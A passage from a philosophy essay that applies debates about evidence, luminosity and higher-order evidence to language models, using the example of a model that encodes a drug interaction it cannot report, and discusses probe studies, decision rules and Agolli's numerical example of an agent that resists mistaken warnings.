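The simplest reply is to accept that access is imperfect. Several philosophers have proposed that people can always tell they feel cold when they feel *clearly* or *intensely* cold. Smithies reports that Williamson dismissed one such proposal as "a pointless compromise". But the clock example shows why approximate access is worth having. Although you can't tell that your evidence includes the hand's being between 21 and 25, you can tell that it includes the hand's being between 19 and 27, because you would know at least that much wherever the hand was between 21 and 25.

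A slight mistake about your evidence also does little harm. When the hand is at 23, your evidence makes it certain that the hand is between 21 and 25. If the hand were at 24, your evidence would make this 80% probable. On the dial with 3,600 positions, moving the hand by one position changes the corresponding probability by less than half a percentage point. An internalist who wants evidence to be able to guide beliefs can easily tolerate errors this small.

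Something similar could happen in a neural network. Suppose that users send a network 801 versions of a question, each giving it slightly more reason to doubt its answer, and its internal confidence in the answer falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. Assume for simplicity that the network has evidence for its answer whenever its confidence is at least 0.5, which is true for the first 401 versions. The network also judges whether it has such evidence, but it can't distinguish confidence levels up to 0.05 apart. For the first 351 versions, its confidence is at least 0.55, so the judgment "I have evidence for this" is safe. For the next 50, the judgment would still be true, but the network could easily have made it when its confidence was just below 0.5. In those 50 cases, it has evidence without being in a position to know that it does.

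Engineers might easily repair the network, unlike a person, by adding a program that reads the confidence score exactly and reports whether it is at least 0.5. Srinivasan accepts that a creature whose confidence jumped at exactly the right point could have luminous conditions, and argues only that humans aren't built that way. So a machine might escape Williamson's argument, at least for some of its internal states. But even perfect access to the score wouldn't reveal to the network why its confidence had fallen, let alone that A and B interact.

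Latent facts are therefore a different problem from borderline cases. A person at the clock can make a slightly weaker claim and be sure that she has evidence for it. In the stored-only variant of the interaction case, the model can't do this, because it can't retrieve even the vaguer fact that the combination is risky. The error can also be enormous, because leaving out the interaction can make a combination that is certainly dangerous look almost certainly safe. Every agent with limited discrimination will have borderline failures, but Williamson's argument doesn't imply that every agent has evidence that no amount of reflection would reveal.

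A defender of Williamson might say that this is only a difference of degree. One memory comes back in a second, another takes an hour, and Sara's would take years of therapy. There is no obvious point at which a fact stops being accessible. But the woman can't detect the exact moment she stops feeling cold either, and she still feels very different at dawn than at noon. Internalists can likewise allow borderline cases of access and still exclude facts that are clearly inaccessible.

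Access internalists may not need to weaken their view. They can require that an agent be able to become aware of a fact without requiring that she be able to tell that it is part of her evidence, as in the case of the expert birdwatcher. The clock is not a counterexample to this version, because you are aware that the hand is between 21 and 25 but can't tell whether your awareness amounts to knowledge. In the stored-only and used-but-not-reportable variants, the model can't become aware of the interaction, so this version still excludes the interaction from the model's evidence.

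Williamson's argument helps defend E=K against the common complaint that it is absurd for someone to have evidence without being able to tell that she has it. If he is right about the clock, everyone who looks at one has such evidence. But even if reflection can't reveal all of our evidence, it doesn't follow that a particular fact it can't reveal is evidence. Under E=K, the interaction between A and B is part of the model's evidence only if the model knows that they interact, and internalists can deny that it does, just as they can deny that Jean knows the date.

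## When a model relies on information its self-assessment lacks

In the used-but-not-reportable variant of the interaction case, the model backs down about A and B because of a fact that it never mentions and that plays no part in its judgment of its own answer. Agolli argues that relying on that judgment alone can make a model worse at telling sound reasoning from unsound reasoning, even though it may seem more reasonable if the fact isn't part of the model's evidence, as access internalists say. Agolli's argument assumes that internal information can affect which answers a model keeps when challenged, and some experiments support this.

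### What makes a model keep its answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave its answer, adjusted to match how often it was right. They then told it that another language model with a given accuracy had chosen the other latitude, and let it answer again. The other model didn't exist. In some trials they also hid Gemma's first answer so that it couldn't just repeat it.

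Gemma's original confidence predicted whether it would switch. When its first answer was hidden, it usually switched if its confidence had been below a threshold, and otherwise usually repeated its answer. The threshold was 0.77 when the adviser was supposedly 50% accurate, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%. These thresholds are much too high. With only two options, Gemma should have switched only when the adviser was more likely to be right than it was, so they should have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. For example, Gemma usually switched even when it was 70% confident and the adviser was supposedly no better than a coin toss.

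This is only a correlation, but there is also causal evidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave the larger Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They altered its activations to resemble those it had when it was more or less confident. It declined 66.5% of the questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. However, models' self-assessments were also related to their behaviour, since the confidence ratings that four models gave when asked helped to predict which questions they would decline, even after taking token probabilities into account.

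Some of the relevant information seems to be missing from these ratings. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer 2,000 questions and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". A probe trained on the model's activations just after each answer, before the model was told about this choice, predicted the decision with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence ratings and token probabilities together scored about 0.82. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was correct, scored only 0.66. Gemma's decision to stand by an answer therefore depends mostly on something other than signs that the answer is right, but Agolli's argument requires a signal that both influences the decision and is a good guide to mistakes.

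### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Agolli's main example is an AI agent that examines a program's code and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any particular error. The warning is mistaken, but the agent can't tell. The code is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether attackers could exploit the function, while the warning is higher-order evidence because it bears on whether the agent reasoned well.

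In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco describes a juror who correctly concludes from the evidence in court that the accused was at fault, then finds that other sensible jurors who heard the same evidence disagree. Their disagreement is higher-order evidence, because it gives her no new information about what the accused did but does give her a reason to think she misjudged what the evidence supports. Greco also counts evidence about which evidence one has as higher-order. Someone looking at the unmarked clock lacks this second kind.

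In the interaction case, the fact that A and B interact would be first-order evidence. A state that indicated only that the model's reasoning had gone wrong would be higher-order evidence, as would a user's remark that chatbots often make mistakes about medicines. A model could have either kind of evidence without the other.

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when a credible warning is mistaken. On one view, the warning defeats the justification the code provided, so the agent should give up its belief. On another, the agent should keep the belief and reject the judgment that it is unjustified. On a third, the agent can be justified in both the belief and that judgment, which would make it epistemically akratic but not irrational.

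Agolli leaves this dispute open and considers a practical argument for deferring to the warnings. If most warnings are accurate and an agent can't tell which ones aren't, it will make fewer mistakes by always deferring than by always holding out. It would do better still by holding out only against the misleading warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. Agolli replies that an AI agent may be able to do it, because it can be sensitive to errors its self-assessment has missed.

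### A thousand warnings

Agolli illustrates the reply with 1,000 conclusions that each receive a warning. The agent reached 100 by sound reasoning and 900 by unsound reasoning, so nine in ten warnings are accurate. It gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each unsound one it keeps, and gets nothing for those it abandons. It scores 0 if it abandons them all and 100 − 900 = −800 if it keeps them all. An agent that can't tell the sound conclusions from the unsound ones therefore clearly does better by deferring to the warnings.

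Now suppose that an internal signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, and scores +50. A conclusion is worth keeping if it is more likely to be sound than not. Before the agent considers the signal, the odds are nine to one against soundness, so the signal has to be more than nine times as likely for a sound conclusion as for an unsound one, and here it is 19 times as likely.

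The agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and doesn't know how reliable the agent is at keeping sound conclusions. It relies on something else, such as a fallible check of the disputed inference, and approves a conclusion only if the check gives a favourable result. Agolli divides the 1,000 conclusions as follows:

| What is present | Sound | Unsound | Does the agent keep it? | Does its self-assessment approve? |
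|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and favourable check | 38 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | Yes | No |
| Favourable check only | 2 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | No | No |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, since it approves 40 sound ones and rejects 880 unsound ones. Despite this accuracy, the agent would do worse if it had to abandon everything that its self-assessment rejected. It would keep only the 39 conclusions in the first row, and its score would fall from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

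The score falls because overruling the agent makes a difference only when the agent would keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. There are 101 such conclusions, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of them. Most of its correct assessments are in the last row, where it rejects 836 unsound conclusions that the agent would have abandoned anyway. Its overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it is right when it disagrees with the agent.

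Agolli made up these figures to show that such a case is possible, and the result is sensitive to them. If the signal were present for 90% of the sound conclusions and 10% of the unsound ones, with the check working as before, the agent would keep 90 of each and score 0. Letting its self-assessment overrule the signal would then raise the score to 34. So even a very informative signal may not justify ignoring a competent self-assessment.

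The self-assessment is useful even in the original example. Suppose that the agent also reports the conclusions it keeps, with the same gains and losses, and can use 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first and withhold the report if it is unsound. For the 101 disputed conclusions, which fail the self-assessment, reporting without verification earns 57 − 44 = 13 points, while verifying them all earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 that pass, verification uses more points than it saves. The agent does best if it keeps all 140 conclusions and verifies only those that fail.

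Agolli also describes an auditing agent that concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly judges the conclusion unsupported, but the agent keeps it. As with the first agent, the conclusion conflicts with the self-assessment, but this agent should give up its conclusion. To decide which to trust, designers have to find out whether an agent's conclusions or its self-assessments are more often right when they conflict. Training an agent only to make the two match could make either one worse.

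### Is the signal evidence?

The agent's self-assessment judges the 57 sound conclusions unjustified without taking the signal into account. If the signal is part of the agent's evidence, that judgment may be mistaken. Otherwise it may be correct, even though the agent would lose points by acting on it.

Agolli thinks some signals have a good claim to be evidence. Suppose a model infers that A and B interact because A blocks an enzyme that the body needs to break down B. Training might have produced a mechanism that checks whether the enzyme A blocks is the same one that breaks down B. If it isn't, the mechanism's state changes and the model revises its conclusion. This state represents whether a step of the inference succeeded and guides what the model revises, so it meets Agolli's standard. Only a further restriction on evidence possession would exclude it.

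Agolli adds two conditions. The reasons for trusting the check must not depend on the disputed conclusion, or the agent could use that conclusion to dismiss any warning about it. The check must also withstand the warning. If the evaluator warns that the model often confuses enzymes with similar names, a successful match between the enzymes counts for much less.

Training could also have produced a cruder signal that is strong whenever the names of the medicines are common. If the model happens to reason better about common medicines, this signal might be strong for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones, and the agent would still score +50. But the signal would not represent anything about the inference, so on Agolli's view its reliability would not be enough to make it evidence.

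An access internalist can reply that even the enzyme check is only a useful mechanism, not a reason that the agent has. A pharmacist might, without realising it, become stubborn when she is right and give in when she is wrong. Colleagues who notice the pattern can treat her stubbornness as evidence that she is right. But until she learns of the pattern, she seems to have no more reason to resist a credible warning than anyone else in her position. Agolli accepts that if the self-assessment included information about how reliably the agent keeps sound conclusions, the agent's having kept a conclusion would become evidence for it, and the conflict would disappear. The internalist can say that the agent gains the evidence only at that point.

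Internalists can also accept all of Agolli's arithmetic, because it shows which policy keeps more sound conclusions without showing which beliefs are justified. Smithies's thesis gives them an argument for the further restriction too, since it implies that nobody can be justified both in believing something and in judging that belief unjustified. Agolli's example doesn't refute this thesis, but it weakens one reason for thinking that such combinations are always irrational, namely that they reveal a general tendency to ignore criticism. The agent keeps 95% of the sound conclusions that its self-assessment rejects and only 5% of the unsound ones.

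The comparison with the stubborn pharmacist is convincing for the signal that responds to common names, but less so for the enzyme check. A closer parallel would be a pharmacist who always corrects herself when the enzymes don't match, but can't say what made her do it. We would naturally say that she noticed the mismatch, and we usually count what people notice as part of their evidence. Internalists would have to say either that she didn't notice it or that what she noticed wasn't evidence until she could bring it to mind.

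On E=K, the agent has evidence that its inference succeeded only if it knows that it did. In Agolli's example, 45 of the 140 conclusions with the signal are unsound, so an agent that trusted the signal would be wrong about nearly a third of them. A belief based on the signal alone would hardly be knowledge. The signal can therefore improve the agent's decisions without giving it evidence in Williamson's sense, though a more reliable signal might do both.

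The task-relative view, which Greco also recommends, offers a way to avoid choosing. The result of the enzyme check could be evidence when the agent decides whether to keep the conclusion, but not when it judges whether the conclusion is justified. The agent's belief and its negative judgment would then each fit the evidence it has for the relevant task. Greco thinks that many puzzles about higher-order evidence arise because philosophers use "evidence" in two such senses without noticing. The task-relative view makes the agent look less irrational, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should act on its negative judgment.

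### Correct answers and sound reasoning

No study has yet found a signal like Agolli's in a real model. The nearest results concern whether a model's final answer is correct. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict from a small model's activations whether its worked solution to a mathematics problem had led to a wrong answer. The probe scored 0.95. When asked to rate their confidence out of five, models gave their wrong solutions an average of 4.55 and their right ones 4.87. The activations therefore seem to contain information that self-assessment mostly lacks.

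But the experiment doesn't show that the model used this information. Changing the activations along the direction the probe had found hardly improved the answers. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts at the same problem gave the right answer only 62% of the time, compared with 60% for the model's default answer and 75% for the most common answer among the 12. This suggests that the probe was partly detecting difficult problems rather than faulty solutions.

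Even a perfect signal of correctness wouldn't be enough, because a model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, as when two mistakes cancel out. It can also reason well from a misprinted leaflet to a false conclusion. A signal that tracked only correctness would lead the model to keep the first conclusion and abandon the second, although only the second came from sound reasoning. Agolli sets this problem aside in the numerical example by assuming that all sound conclusions are true and all unsound ones false.

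Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied individual steps in failed solutions to mathematics problems. They had the model continue several times from different points in each solution to find the fatal step, after which it almost never reached the right answer. In the larger of their two models, a probe trained on final answers rated 81% of the solutions that one step had ruined as more likely right than wrong. No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the length of the solution. A step the model can't recover from isn't necessarily unsound, however. The paper also cites work in which a probe estimated whether individual steps were correct, which comes closer to soundness.

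Other work suggests that researchers could easily mistake another signal for one of soundness. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the internal difference between valid and invalid arguments was roughly parallel to the difference between true and false statements. Such a signal might respond to how plausible a conclusion is rather than how well the model argued for it. Since most pairs of medicines are safe together, it could count in favour of keeping the false answer about A and B. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises a related worry about probes that seem to distinguish kinds of reasoning. Researchers usually take examples of each kind from a different dataset, so a probe may only be detecting the questions' wording or layout.

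### The double-dissociation test

Agolli proposes looking for a real signal of soundness by using problems for which researchers know whether the reasoning was sound, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning. Researchers would also vary the warnings so that assertive warnings, and warnings from sources with good records, were sometimes wrong. They would then take the conclusions that the model's self-assessment rejects and measure how much more often the signal appears with sound reasoning than with unsound reasoning. In the numerical example, the self-assessment rejects 60 sound conclusions and 880 unsound ones. For most of the rejected conclusions with the signal to be sound, the signal would have to be more than 880/60, or about 15, times as likely to appear with a sound conclusion as with an unsound one.

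The next step would be to test whether the model uses the signal without its self-assessment having access to it. Agolli's test has two parts:

- Researchers keep the warning and the evaluator's record the same, and strengthen or weaken the signal. This should change whether the model keeps its conclusion, but not what its self-assessment says.
- Researchers keep the signal the same and change the evaluator's record. This should change the self-assessment, but the model should still keep its conclusions when the signal is strong.

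Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Both parts are necessary because, with only the first, an unchanged self-assessment could mean that it never responds to anything. The second part shows that the self-assessment does respond to relevant information it can access.

One experiment resembles the first part. Kumaran took a direction in Gemma 4's activations associated with its token probabilities, removed what it shared with the model's reported confidence, and altered the activations along what remained. This changed how often the model withheld its answers. But the experiment involved no warning, and it didn't show that the model's self-assessment stayed the same. Altering the activations along a direction specific to reported confidence also changed the model's decisions, which suggests that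 self-assessment and behaviour share some causes.

In the interaction case, researchers could strengthen or weaken the encoded interaction and see whether the model backs down more or less often while its judgment about whether its answer is justified stays the same. They could then vary how reliable the person objecting has been. If both parts of the test succeeded, and the model also used its conclusion as a premise in further reasoning, there would be good reason to say that it has two attitudes with different grounds. Getting a model to contradict itself by asking it two different questions would not be enough.

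Success would not settle whether the signal is evidence, because both the enzyme check and the signal that responds to common names could pass. To tell them apart, researchers would also have to alter the inference. If they changed the enzyme in one premise, the enzyme check should detect that the inference no longer holds, whether the medicines were common or obscure. The cruder signal would not change if the medicines' names stayed the same.

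## What a model ought to do when it encodes a relevant fact

Even if researchers knew exactly what a language model encodes and uses, they would still need a standard for judging what it recommends. They could judge a recommendation by how it turns out, by the model's evidence, or by the model's beliefs. These standards can yield different verdicts on A and B. Applying the evidence-based standard also requires a theory of what evidence is.

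### Three ways to judge a choice

In 1991 Frank Jackson described a doctor who must choose between three drugs. Fred Feldman's *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) adds numbers to the example. Dr Jill knows that drug X will cure her patient, John, but with uncomfortable side effects. She also knows that one of Y and Z would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which. A complete cure is worth 100, a cure with side effects 75, no treatment −50 and death −100.

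Whichever of Y and Z is the cure would produce the best outcome. The best drug given Jill's evidence is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Y and Z each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and X has an expected value of 75, so she should prescribe X. If she were irrationally certain that Y was the cure, Y would be best given her beliefs.

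*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's distinction between corresponding senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing she believed what the available evidence gave her decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true.

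Jill knows that X is not the drug that would turn out best. To have the highest chance of choosing the best drug, she would have to gamble on Y or Z. Most people think that would be reckless, which suggests that the evidence-relative standard is not just a method of guessing what the facts require. Some philosophers think the standards can't conflict, because each uses "ought" in a different sense. *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* replies that a dispute remains even then, because Jill can prescribe only one drug and still has to decide which sense to act on.

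We can't apply the evidence-relative standard until we say what the doctor's evidence is. Suppose she once read a trial report showing that Y was the cure, but now can't recall it however hard she tries. If evidence has to be open to reflection, Y still has an expected value of 0 and she should prescribe X. If evidence is knowledge and she still knows what the report showed, Y has an expected value of 100 and prescribing X goes against her evidence.

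### The interaction case in numbers

Suppose that taking A and B together is worth 10 if they do not interact and −100 if they do, and that taking one of them alone is worth 6. If *p* is the probability that they interact, the expected value of recommending both is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is higher than 6 as long as *p* is below 4/110, or about 3.6%.

Suppose the model can report that about 2% of pairs like A and B interact, and nothing more specific. If its evidence is limited to what it can report, recommending both is the better choice, worth 10 − 2.2 = 7.8. If its evidence also includes the interaction it encodes but cannot report, that interaction has probability 1, so recommending both is worth −100 and is clearly wrong. The model could give the same answer for the same reasons in either case. If the model is instead certain that the combination is safe, recommending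 both is worth 10 relative to its beliefs.

If we count the interaction as evidence, the evidence-relative standard agrees with the facts, since the combination is dangerous. This agreement doesn't establish the externalist's claim that the model had the evidence, because we could get the same agreement by pretending that Jill knew which drug was the cure. A bad outcome also doesn't show that the model chose badly given what it could report. If it recommended both medicines in each of 100 pairs, two of which interacted, the average value would be 7.8, compared with 6 if it always recommended one alone.

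### Checking first

The model may also be able to check before it answers. Suppose that a check would reveal any interaction. If it finds none, the model recommends both medicines, and if it finds one, the model recommends only one of them. The expected value before costs is

0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92.

This is 2.12 more than recommending both without checking, so the check is worth making whenever its drawbacks total less than 2.12. These could include computation and the user's time, measured on the same scale. The table shows the results if they total 0.5.

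| What the model does | Expected value if the interaction is not evidence | Expected value if the interaction is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends both | 7.8 | −100 |
| Recommends one alone | 6 | 6 |
| Checks, then recommends | 9.42 | 5.5 |

If the interaction is already part of the model's evidence, the model should recommend one medicine alone straight away, so checking first is a waste. But checking is much better than recommending both. Internalists and externalists can therefore agree that a model that would otherwise call the combination safe should make a quick check first.

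Checking is most useful in the variant where another question elicits the fact. The model can list A's interactions before it answers, find B on the list and change its recommendation. A check that revealed an interaction only half the time but never raised a false alarm would still be worth 1.06, half as much as the perfect check.

In the used-but-not-reportable variant, listing A's interactions doesn't help, but the model could raise an objection to its own answer and see whether it withdraws the answer. Suppose it does so for 90% of dangerous pairs and 10% of harmless ones. Recommending one medicine alone whenever it withdraws its answer would raise the expected value by about 1.52. An access internalist can approve of this check because once the withdrawal is in writing, the model can reason from it.

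No such check works in the stored-only variant, because no question or objection brings the encoded fact out. The model could look up A and B in a reference work, and by the calculation it should do so at any cost below 2.12. But it would then learn about the interaction from the reference work, without using the copy in its weights. Internalists and externalists disagree most sharply when the model has nothing to consult. An internalist will say that it should recommend both, while an externalist who thinks storage is enough for evidence will say that it should not, even though the model could not discover why by reflection. E=K doesn't require the externalist answer here, since the model hardly seems to know the fact.

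Elga and Rayo offer a decision rule that doesn't require settling what the model's evidence is as a whole. An act is rational if it has the highest expected value according to the row of the agent's access table for its present situation. If the row for the direct question gives the interaction a probability of 0.02, then under the rule the model should run a check that costs less than 2.12. When the model lists A's interactions, it in effect moves to a row that contains the fact.

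But the rule works only as well as the information in the row allows. For probabilities below 3.6%, a perfect check is worth 106*p*. If the row contains only the false information that A and B are safe together, *p* is 0 and the rule allots no effort to checking. The model would then miss the interaction even if a single self-query would reveal it. It would do better if the row also included its error rate, for example that it wrongly calls 2% of pairs safe when asked directly. The rule could then justify a check even if nothing in the row singled out A and B.

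### Does evidence depend on the choice?

So far the options have affected what the model should do but not what its evidence is. Weatherson argues in *Knowledge* (2024) that they can affect both. In one of his games, a player sees a red sentence and a blue sentence, chooses a colour, and says whether the sentence in that colour is true. She wins $50 if she is right and nothing otherwise.

Parveen is playing the game in a restaurant where she has just seen her old friend Rahul, who she thought was in Italy. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four" and the blue one is "Rahul is in this restaurant." Ordinarily we would say that Rahul's presence is part of her evidence, since she saw him and could rely on his being there when deciding whether to go over and greet him. But in the game, her only rational choice is to say that the red sentence is true. If Rahul's presence were part of her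 evidence while she played, its probability would be 1 and choosing blue would be just as good. Weatherson concludes that it stops being part of her evidence when she starts to play.

One could say instead that her evidence never included anything so easily mistaken. Weatherson replies that the same argument applies to almost anything we observe, so we would have too little evidence to know much about the world. Another reply is that she keeps the evidence but can't be certain she has it, like someone looking at the unmarked clock. Weatherson objects to a similar proposal about knowledge, arguing that the player can't be certain of the rules either, since game shows sometimes break their promises. But doubt about the rules affects both colours equally, while doubt about Rahul counts only against blue. So the second reply still seems promising to me, and it allows the sensible choice to change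 while the evidence stays the same.

People often describe theories of this kind as making knowledge depend on how much is at stake. Weatherson rejects that description and says that what matters is long odds. Suppose a risky choice gains *G* over a safe one if a proposition is true and loses *L* if it is false. The risk is worth taking only if

probability that it is true / probability that it is false > *L* / *G*.

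The required odds can be long either because *L* is large or because *G* is tiny. For example, Darja remembers reading that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated on 28 June 1914. She will win $50 if she gives the right date, and she may look it up on her phone first. Little is at stake, but looking it up takes almost no effort, so answering from memory is a bad risk. Weatherson thinks the best explanation of this is that she doesn't know the date in this situation.

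The same formula applies to a harmless pair of medicines, C and D, with the values we gave A and B. If the probability that they are safe together is 0.98, the odds are 49 to 1. Compared with recommending one alone, recommending both gains 4 or loses 106, so the odds need to be better than 26.5 to 1, and they are. But if the model could make a perfect check that reduced the value of the outcome by 0.5, recommending both without checking would gain 0.5 or lose 105.5 compared with checking first, so the odds would have to be better than 211 to 1. On Weatherson's view, the model therefore doesn't know that C and D are safe together while that check is available, even if it would count as knowing this otherwise.

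Weatherson imagines an interpreter who decides doubtful cases about evidence by assigning people the evidence that makes their choices rational. Suppose it is unclear whether *p* is part of someone's evidence, and the rest of her evidence makes *p* 90% probable. She can take a bet that wins 1 if *p* is true and loses 100 if it is false. The bet's expected value is 1 if *p* is part of her evidence and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 if it isn't. The average of the two is −4.05, which is worse than declining, so she should decline and the interpreter should say that *p* is not part of her evidence.

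Weatherson admits that taking a simple average looks arbitrary. He defends it with a result from game theory about two players who do best by coordinating. If at least one player is slightly unsure of the payoffs, eliminating bad strategies step by step leads both to the less risky way of coordinating. The person deciding about the bet is similarly unsure of the payoffs because people don't know exactly what their evidence is.

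In Weatherson's examples, treating the doubtful proposition as evidence would encourage a risk, whereas treating a latent danger as evidence would discourage one. If it is unclear whether the interaction is part of the model's evidence, recommending both is worth either 7.8 or −100, which average −46.1, while recommending one alone is worth 6 either way. Weatherson doesn't discuss such a case, but his method seems to imply that the model should recommend one alone and that the interpreter should count the interaction as evidence. This reasoning could apply to the used-but-not-reportable variant. It wouldn't help with the stored-only variant unless we already had some reason to think the model had the evidence.

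It is strange that a fact should become part of a model's evidence because ignoring it would be disastrous, even if caution is a good policy with medicines. That sounds less like a theory of evidence than a rule for acting when we are unsure what an agent's evidence is. Weatherson's view also conflicts with E=K, as he accepts, because it allows someone to know things that are not part of her evidence.

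### A standard to follow or a standard for judging

People disagree about the stored-only variant partly because they disagree about what the evidence-relative standard is for. Many internalists want a standard that an agent can follow while deciding. Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, quotes Jackson's remark that a guide to action must be "present to the agent's mind". A model can't follow the advice to avoid combinations that its weights represent as dangerous if it can't find out which ones they are.

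Others may want a standard for judging the model from outside. Developers who find that two models wrongly recommend A and B together will want to know whether either encodes the interaction. They might train a model that lacks the fact on better sources, and train one that stores the fact to retrieve it. An externalist can say that only the model with the fact went against its evidence. But developers can make the same distinction by saying that only one model encodes the fact, so their purpose alone gives us little reason to call the encoded fact evidence.

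Externalists can also reply that internalist standards often fail to guide people. Fred Feldman argues that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value. A real doctor could choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs, not counting doses and combinations. For each choice, she would have to list every possible outcome with its value and its probability on her evidence, which nobody can do. However, the objection applies to a literal calculation over every possible outcome, and a model can compare three options for A and B without doing that calculation.

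Srinivasan replies more generally that if Williamson is right about luminosity, people can't always tell what an internalist rule requires either. It would be unfair, then, to reject an externalist rule merely because it sometimes fails to guide people. We don't ordinarily demand perfect guidance anyway. Srinivasan gives the example of a rule that the host of a Passover meal should set one more place than there will be guests. The rule is easy to use, even though an unexpected guest may make the host's count wrong.

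She also argues that people can break any rule without deserving blame. Fred knows he ought to give to the more effective of two charities, does thorough research, and chooses the wrong one because the evidence is misleading. He has broken the rule, but only through bad luck. Similarly, if a model has no way of discovering that A and B interact, that is a good reason not to blame it, but it doesn't show that the model's recommendation met the right standard.

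Internalists could say that their rules guide people more often, even if not always. Srinivasan replies that this is largely an empirical question, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often know the outside world better than their own minds. This may be a worse problem for language models, several of which couldn't report a setting that controlled their own output. It might be easier for a model to follow the rule "Never recommend a pair that the leaflet warns against" than to act on an accurate report of its own confidence.

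Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, accepts that no single interesting rule about an agent's mental states can guide it in every situation, but argues that in every situation some such rule can. For example, someone who is just barely cold may be unable to follow a rule for people who are cold, but she may know that she isn't hot, and then she can follow a rule for people who aren't hot.

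Bradley then combines all such rules into an "Uber-norm", which specifies what to do for each total body of evidence an agent might have access to. The agent needn't know which part applies to her. If all she knows about her state is that she is cold, the part for people in that position applies, even if she doesn't know that this is all she knows. Bradley says she can follow the norm by responding reliably to the relevant facts, just as speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state.

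This is a good answer to Srinivasan, but it makes the used-but-not-reportable variant harder for internalists. The model in that variant responds to the encoded interaction, since it backs down about A and B but not about harmless pairs. Bradley suggests that a state can guide an agent if it is well enough integrated with the systems that control behaviour, even if the agent has no explicit knowledge of it. An internalist who accepts this needs another reason to deny that the interaction can guide the model. In the stored-only variant, the model doesn't respond to the interaction in this way, so Bradley's reply doesn't make it easier to count the fact as evidence.

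Hughes, in *Epistemology Without Guidance*, argues that guidance should play no part in choosing between internalism and externalism. Sepielli, in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, accepts, within limits, the usual claim that people who are uncertain of the facts need subjective rules to guide them, but thinks nobody has given a satisfactory explanation of why. If Hughes is right, a model's inability to use a stored fact doesn't by itself show that it lacks the evidence. But a theory of evidence that ignores guidance will also be less useful for telling the model what to do.

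One way to serve both purposes is to judge an act by one standard and choose by another. Fred Feldman discusses such a proposal by Mark Timmons, on which the right act is the one that would turn out best, but someone who doesn't know which act that is should use expected value and isn't to blame if things then go badly. Feldman objects that ordinary people can't carry out this procedure either, but developers could do the calculation for many questions at once and train a model to follow a simple rule based on the result. If the model can retrieve interactions by listing them, the rule might be to list them before recommending any combination. If it can't retrieve them or look them up, then with these values, recommending both medicines for pairs like A and B would do better on average than always recommending one alone, even though the developers know that the model's weights encode some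 of the dangerous pairs.
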